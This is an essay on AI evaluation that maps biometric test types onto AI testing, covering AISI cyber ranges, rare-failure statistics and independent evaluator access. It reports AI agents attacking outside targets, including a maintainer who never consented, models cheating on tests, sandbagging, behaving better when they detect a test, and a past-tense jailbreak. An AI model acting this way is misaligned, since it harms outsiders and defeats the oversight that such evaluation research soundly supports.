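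A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. A real attacker would have to obtain that access first, and the test can't measure how often they would succeed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain the difference between the models, but it could explain part of the perfect scores. AISI could check this by correcting the error and running the range again.

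The next range will need defenders anyway. AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would stop distinguishing between the most capable models, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). This has now happened with Zero Energy, where both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

### Warnings in the earlier scores

Before July, capability scores had given fair warning that these models were skilled attackers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk but not "Critical", a rating it reserves for models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, where they had help from a stronger model, hundreds of other agents and login details that people had left exposed. The same model later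 failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a staged network. A low score for one agent on one staged network is therefore weak evidence that real networks are safe from it.

The scores were much less informative about whether a model would stay within its task. METR (2025) had already found models cheating in its tests although they knew that users didn't want this, and The Decoder reports that METR had since documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its own models, but its checks before release did not reveal anything this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

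An agent with an internet connection may affect people outside the test, unlike a face recognition camera that performs badly at a staged checkpoint. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had never agreed to take part in a test. Testers therefore need to take the same precautions as if the agent were already working on live systems. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It is introducing monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks to confirm that every exercise has a permitted solution.

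Better isolation makes the tests less realistic, because human attackers have internet access and an agent without it may seem less capable than it is. AISI is building finer network controls to keep some of that realism, and staff must now justify any internet access they give an agent.

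## What carries over from biometrics and what does not

The three kinds of biometric test work well as categories for sorting evidence about AI systems. They are less useful for predicting how those systems will behave, because AI models differ from face and fingerprint matchers in ways that affect what a test can show. The table summarises the results of each kind of test for biometrics and AI.

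| Test | What it caught | What it missed | Who can run it | Can it be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology evaluation | Large differences between algorithms, rare false matches, changes between model versions | Passengers the cameras never photographed, correct advice that users left out, faults that only a maintainer would notice | Anyone with the software and the data, though often only the developer has realistic data | Yes, if the software is deterministic |
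| Scenario evaluation | Bad pairings of camera and matcher, users' trouble with chatbots, agents that attacked outsiders | Airlines that skipped the check, replies that slowed down under load, how often real users make each request | A laboratory that can recruit people or build a safe environment | Approximately |
| Operational evaluation | Failed networks, ignored warnings, families who lost rations | Wanted people who raised no alert, misuse that nobody detected | The operator, or outsiders whom the operator or the law lets in | No, but it can continue while the system is in use |

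Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even a test on fixed prompts gives slightly different results each time. Testers can run every prompt several times and report the spread. The problem is harder when a developer alters or withdraws a model, because outsiders can then no longer rerun the test on the original version.

### The gap has no fixed size or direction

The cases show that developers cannot get a model's failure rate in use by adjusting its score by a standard amount. In the table, the ratio is the failure rate in the more realistic setting divided by the rate in the less realistic one.

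| Case | Failure | Less realistic | More realistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | Traveller not identified | about 1% | about 22% | about 20 |
| Essex Police | Person on the watchlist missed | 11% | 49% | about 4.5 |
| Essex Police | False alert | 45 expected | 4 recorded | about 1/11 |
| Medical chatbots | No relevant condition named | 5% | over 65% | over 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.11% | about 1/60 |
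| GPT-5.4 | Violent content | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1/1,200 |

Extremist content has no usable ratio, because GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts but some in real use. In the simulated AI market built by Dave and colleagues, benchmark scores can also be higher or lower than users' satisfaction.

Whether a test makes a system look better or worse than it is depends mostly on what the tester left out or added. Skipping a step, such as photographing the passenger, makes the system look better, while using prompts that defeated earlier models makes it look worse. The result also depends on who judges the output, as when maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed their tests.

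Forecasts were much more accurate when the test inputs resembled real ones and the forecast covered only the part tested. NIST's simulation came within about a percentage point of the airport matcher's result, and OpenAI's replays were typically within a factor of 1.5.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, sorts test tasks by origin: real operation, a sample that represents real use, or the evaluator's own design. OpenAI's replays use a sample, while exam questions and hard prompts are designed. All three are technology evaluations in biometric terms, but only a representative sample can show how often a failure will occur. Testers who apply the biometric categories to AI therefore need to add this distinction.

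### Why tests of the same system disagree

Wayman and colleagues start from the physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that no experiment tests one hypothesis alone, because every result also depends on the apparatus, the conditions and the experimenter's other assumptions. A biometric test likewise measures the software together with the room, the season, and the volunteers' attitudes and habits. Wayman and colleagues conclude that the three types of test measure "incommensurate quantities", so it should not be surprising when their results differ widely.

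One example is a device that recognises people by the shape of their hand. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tested it in 1991 and measured false acceptance and false rejection rates of 0.2%. In 1993 it tested a nearly identical device at the same threshold, and both rates were 5%. An internal inquiry found that one volunteer had been experimenting with hand placement without recording it. In 2000 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a very similar device and measured rates of 0.7% and 0.5%. A margin of error based only on the number of attempts would not have accounted for the volunteer's behaviour.

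"Incommensurate" is probably too strong, though. At the airports, someone had measured each step, so most of the gap in at least two months could be traced to missing photographs. Nobody measured the steps in Essex, so the difference between 89% and 51% remains unexplained.

NIST's wording is a good example for AI developers to follow. After Congress asked it to certify technology for checking visa applicants, NIST certified the systems' accuracy "on the datasets used in the test". It added that this did not certify any system for a specific government application, which would also depend on factors such as image quality and response time. If an AI safety score carried a similar label, few readers would mistake it for a guarantee of a product's safety.

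### One task or many

A face matcher compares faces, while a general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as writing code and discussing a divorce. In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit supported by AI companies, similarly contrasted general-purpose models with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Testers can easily decide what to check in the X-ray software because it has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and its risks are well understood. With a general-purpose model, they may not know in advance which abilities or risks to look for.

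However, each operational biometric test also covered only one system at one building, not face recognition in general. John Howard, who worked on the DHS rallies and now runs an AI testing company, warns in Biometric Update's *John Howard reflects on DHS biometrics evaluations and the AI testing landscape* that a system with very few errors in one use can make an enormous number in another. Testers can likewise evaluate one AI application at a time. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. A tester can count that error because the shop knows its real policy.

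Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from one deployment are hard to compare with results from another. A developer with thousands of business customers also can't test every product built on its model. Testing individual deployments doesn't work for misuse either, because the attacker chooses the application. Model-level tests of dangerous abilities are therefore still necessary, even though they predict ordinary use poorly.

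### When judges disagree about the right answer

Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but whether medical advice was good enough depends partly on who judges it. The physicians who rated visits at Penda Health agreed with each other only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

Biometric testers have a milder version of this problem because answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose a key lists 1,010 pairs of photographs as showing the same person, but ten pairs show twins. A perfect matcher rejects those ten and gets a false non-match rate of about 1%. A weaker matcher that confuses twins gets credit for agreeing with the key. Wayman and colleagues point out that labelling mistakes penalise the most accurate software most. Benchmarks have the same problem once models know more than the people who wrote the answers.

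NIST refuses to report error rates below the level of labelling mistakes, and AI testers could adapt this practice. They could measure how often their judges disagree, and decline to rank models when that disagreement could explain the difference in their scores. This works when judges disagree because some of them are mistaken. If they disagree because they have different values, for instance about how much flattery is acceptable, it would be more honest to report what share of them objected. Judges would disagree less about some outcomes, such as whether a patient needed emergency care.

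### A face does not know about the test

Wayman and colleagues note that volunteers and experimenters who see a biometric system's decisions generally adjust what they do to get a favourable result. A tester can recruit more volunteers so that one person's odd habits matter less, but copies of an AI model share the same training. If the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, running the test 10,000 times will still overstate how well it behaves in deployment, however precise the estimate.

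Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The best remedy so far is to make the test resemble real use, as OpenAI's replays did for ordinary chats. This is harder for agents, but developers can compare an agent's results in staged tests with its results in closely monitored real work, and give the staged results less weight if the two differ. Biometrics offers little help here because fingerprint matchers don't infer what an examiner is looking for.

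### Results that expire

By the time a slow trial of an AI product ends, the version tested may no longer exist, because a developer may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool within weeks. Biometric software changes too. For example, NEC's October 2018 algorithm was far better than its June version. But an airport can use one algorithm for years.

Some tests can be done quickly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. More detailed tests of particular dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks. Realistic simulations of an attack are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release.

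A product's operator could follow a similar schedule, repeating stored tests after every change, running new trials after large changes, and monitoring real use continuously. It would have to decide which changes are large, and its intuition may be wrong. At Penda, for example, delivering the same model's advice faster and coaching the staff probably mattered more than a better model would have. An unexpected change in the stored tests' scores could also prompt a new trial. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones, because they may come from a faulty test or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

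### Attackers who learn

Wayman and colleagues observe that real impostors will probably try harder than the volunteers in a staged test. AI testers can measure attacks separately, as biometric testers do.

Attacks on AI models spread more easily than attacks on biometric systems. A forged fingerprint imitates one person, while a prompt that gets round a model's safety training may work for anyone who copies it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round this training.

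A success rate per attempt is also misleading when attackers can easily make many attempts. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. It would be more useful to report how long skilled attackers needed for their first success, whether the same method worked on other requests, and how quickly the developer fixed the flaw. These results should also be dated, because attackers will have learned more by the following month.

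### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

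The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that any failure would be noticed. If the grader detects only half the failures, three million clean trials show only that the failure rate is below two in a million. The fastest attack on AISI's hardest practice network cost an estimated $50. At that price, three million runs would cost $150 million, and they might have to be repeated for a new model version.

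For harms such as epidemics, waiting for failures would be wrong even if someone could afford to count them.

Testers can do better by dividing the problem into parts:

failure rate = how often dangerous conditions arise × how often the system fails in them.

If the conditions arise in one run in 1,000, showing an overall failure rate below one in a million requires showing a rate below one in 1,000 under those conditions. That takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of three million. The two rates can be far apart. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the overall rate was about one run in 23,500, but the rate for Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise was about 80%.

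This method covers only conditions that someone has thought of, and the estimate of how often they arise may be wrong. Addressing the remaining risk requires limits that work however the model behaves, such as a network connection that physically can't reach the outside world.

### Positions on the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues write that tests before deployment don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They give three reasons: benchmarks often don't measure the ability they are meant to, good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, including for unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

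The diagnosis is convincing, but the word "gap" suggests a single problem that better benchmarks could fix. Better benchmarks would not have given the airports working cameras or Jharkhand's families exception rules that worked.

Advocates of testing in context want evaluators to start with the setting where people will use the system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes asking the people affected what matters to them, turning their answers into things evaluators can observe, and deciding which of these evaluators need to observe in real use. Its example is a rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Recruiters short of time may look only at the top names, so the tool could change who gets hired in ways that a test of its rankings would miss.

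This is good advice for the rail operator, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model before anyone knows all its uses. The example is also hypothetical, so it is not yet evidence that the method leads to better decisions.

Data from real use can also mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating records that organisations collect to satisfy regulators as a performance test. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company with fewer disengagements may have safer cars, or it may have chosen easier roads. National crash reports have a different weakness, since they don't include the distance driven.

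Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches. The recorded event may not represent safety, the number of opportunities for failure may be missing, the conditions may differ, and the operator may control what gets recorded. They propose stating the assumptions about each in an "evaluation contract" before anyone uses the data to compare systems. Such a contract would make Essex Police's false alert rate much easier to interpret by defining what counts as a face and specifying whether operators log the alerts they dismiss.

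The Frontier Model Forum has its own three-part classification. Relative capability assessments check whether a new model is weaker than, or similar to, one already judged safe. Bottleneck assessments test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. Threat simulations have people or AI agents carry out a substantial part of an attack in a safe setting.

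Relative capability assessments are mostly technology evaluations, and threat simulations are scenario evaluations. Bottleneck assessments can be either. None is an operational evaluation, and the Forum's report explicitly excludes monitoring after deployment. That makes sense because its purpose is to decide before release whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Its classification suits that decision better than the biometric one does, because it starts with the threat and requires evidence that is harder to gather only when easier tests are inconclusive.

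But it can't show whether the safeguards work once millions of people use the product. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that its simulations remove some obstacles a real attacker would face, as the Active Site trial did.

### Who could test systems in actual use?

The operator usually has the best data and the strongest interest in a good result. Lin and colleagues cite the self-driving company Waymo, whose mileage records made it possible to compare its crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Public crash reports could not have supported that comparison. Outsiders therefore need access to the operator's records and enough independence to publish what they find.

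Frontier developers began to provide more of this access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from agents the companies use themselves.

In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had started to receive access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of model design. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*,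 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed such ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its access still has value because a company can't easily dismiss a published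 objection from someone who has seen its internal records.

Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. No standards for such evaluators exist yet. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. There may also be too few qualified people. Howard told Biometric Update that the private sector lacks independent AI testers and that every organisation will need them within four years, though he now sells that service.

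Even excellent assessors working inside a developer could run only part of an operational evaluation. They can draw their own sample of conversations and check the developer's graders, but they can't see whether a clinic's patients recovered or a shop's customers got their money. They would need help from the organisation that uses the product to find that out. GAO's staff discovered one airport's failing cameras by going there and watching people board.

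### A safety report for one agent

An online shop might use an AI agent to read customers' messages, look up their orders and pay refunds of up to $200. The agent's safety report would first identify the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and filters, and list the changes that require new tests. The figures below are invented to show how the three parts would fit together.

| Part | What the testers do | Result | What remains unknown |
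|---|---|---|---|
| Technology evaluation | Run the model on 10,000 randomly chosen past requests that two people have already judged | Wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims and accepts 1% of invalid ones; the two people disagreed on 0.3% | Whether customers will give the agent the facts it needs |
| Scenario evaluation | Ask 1,000 volunteers to use the complete product without real money, and stage 3,000 runs with faulty order records | 6% of volunteers give up; no payments above the limit in the staged runs | How often records are faulty in real use |
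| Operational evaluation | Follow customers for three months, with a random tenth served by human staff instead | 91.1% of customers owed a refund receive it, compared with 93% of those served by staff | Fraud that nobody detects |

A separate entry for attacks would list the attackers' skill, the hours they spent and the time to their first success. In the operational part, an outside assessor would choose which customers to contact, including some who never complained.

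The report would then account for every failure. Of 1,000 customers who are owed a refund, 60 give up before the agent finds their order. The agent wrongly refuses 19 of the other 940, and the payment system fails for 10 more, so 911 get their money. A perfect model would have helped only 19 of the 89 who got no refund, so the shop should first make it easier for customers to find their order numbers.

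Rare failures need a separate calculation. Even if the agent attempted no oversized payments in 3,000 test runs with faulty records, it could still attempt one in up to 1 in 1,000 such cases. If the shop handles a million requests a year and 1 in 1,000 involves a faulty record, it could see up to about one attempt a year. The shop can accept this risk if its payment software, which the agent can't change, rejects anything above $200. If the agent enforces the limit, the shop should fix that before it lets the agent handle real money.
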